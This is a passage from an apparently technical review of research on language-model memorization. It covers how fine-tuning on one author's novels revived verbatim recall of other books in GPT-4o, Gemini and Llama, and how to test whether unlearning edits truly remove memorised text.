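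In other words, learning A had pulled some weights away from the values that suit B, and leaving A out ends that competition. Eichin and colleagues found that other text works against recited passages during training, which suggests that such competition happens. But the approximation assumes small changes near a minimum, and developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches one.

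Recall can therefore rise after retraining but fall after an edit, even for the same two passages. We can't tell from either result alone how much the passages share.

By the first formula, a small step that makes A more likely changes B's loss in the opposite direction from a step that makes A less likely. Any overlap that spreads suppression from A to B should therefore also spread revival. Yoon and colleagues report such an overlap. Gradients for text in the same form as the forgotten answers aligned closely with gradients for the answers themselves.

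### Training on one author revives others

Fine-tuning on some books can also revive recall of others with no obvious connection to them. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries of Haruki Murakami's novels into full prose. They then tested the models on 51 books by 32 other authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row from any of these books.

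Their main measure is the share of a book's words that fall within a matching run of at least five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. They exclude phrases already in the prompt. After fine-tuning on Murakami, this share averaged 48.5% across books and models.

Matching five words in a row is a weak test of recall, since text that a fine-tuned model generated for one book covered 11.1% of an unrelated book. About three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. So on average, roughly 3% of a book came back in long runs, but the amount varied widely between books. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of over 50 words, but nothing longer than 20 words from John Grisham's *The Client*. More popular test books generally had higher coverage.

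Several controls help narrow down the cause:

- Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave results very similar to those with Murakami, so there is nothing special about his novels.
- Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as Murakami's when the test book was Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.
- Machine-written stories raised coverage of the same book only slightly and produced almost no long runs, so practice at expanding summaries isn't enough.
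- Summaries that shared more wording or meaning with the original did not lead to noticeably longer matches.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning text must overlap with what the model saw in its original training. The evidence is thin, because the comparison uses only one test book and machine-written stories also differ from novels in style. Fine-tuning on new novels that no model had seen would show whether overlap or style explains the result.

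Meta released versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after instruction tuning, which allows a comparison. The earlier version reproduced up to 92% of a book by the five-word measure. Instruction tuning cut the figures to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised them again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Two French novels showed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning text was in English.

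Instruction tuning had therefore hidden the books without removing them. Because instruction tuning is not a targeted edit, this result doesn't show that text would also come back after BalancedSubnet or the K-FAC edit. The result also doesn't measure untraining or unlearning, since no one had tried to remove these books from the model.

### What the revived books share

Murakami's novels don't contain the text of *Coraline*, so the fine-tuning must have made text already in the weights easier to retrieve. It did this for dozens of books at once, which suggests that reciting them depends on something they share. This supports a shared process more than a shared location, because changing one step used in all recitation would be enough to bring back recall of all the books together.

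The common element may also come before recital begins. Instruction-tuned models tend to write in their own style. Given a summary of *Coraline*, for example, GPT-4o produced ornate prose about whispering shadows. Fine-tuning on novels makes novelistic wording more likely, including the real opening words of a passage, and those words could then cue the rest, as in the *Harry Potter* experiments. On this account, fine-tuning doesn't change how the model recites a passage, but makes it produce the opening words more often. Training on web passages with ParaPO made models less likely to recite books, perhaps because it made such opening words less likely.

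Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that models store memorised text in a network of associations by meaning. The fine-tuned models often recited a different passage from the one summarised. Such passages made up 39.9% of GPT-4o's matching runs of more than 20 words. These passages were 4.4 times as likely as expected by chance to come from the tenth of the book most similar to the prompt. But these comparisons are within single books, where characters and places recur, so they don't show that unrelated books are linked.

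The same kind of fine-tuning could show whether the K-FAC edit deletes text or only blocks recital. Researchers would train an edited OLMo-2 on prose containing none of the test passages, then check whether it recites the web passages and quotations again. If it did, the edit must have left them in the weights. If they stayed lost, but the same training revived them after BalancedSubnet, the K-FAC edit would probably have removed something needed for recital that further training cannot easily replace.
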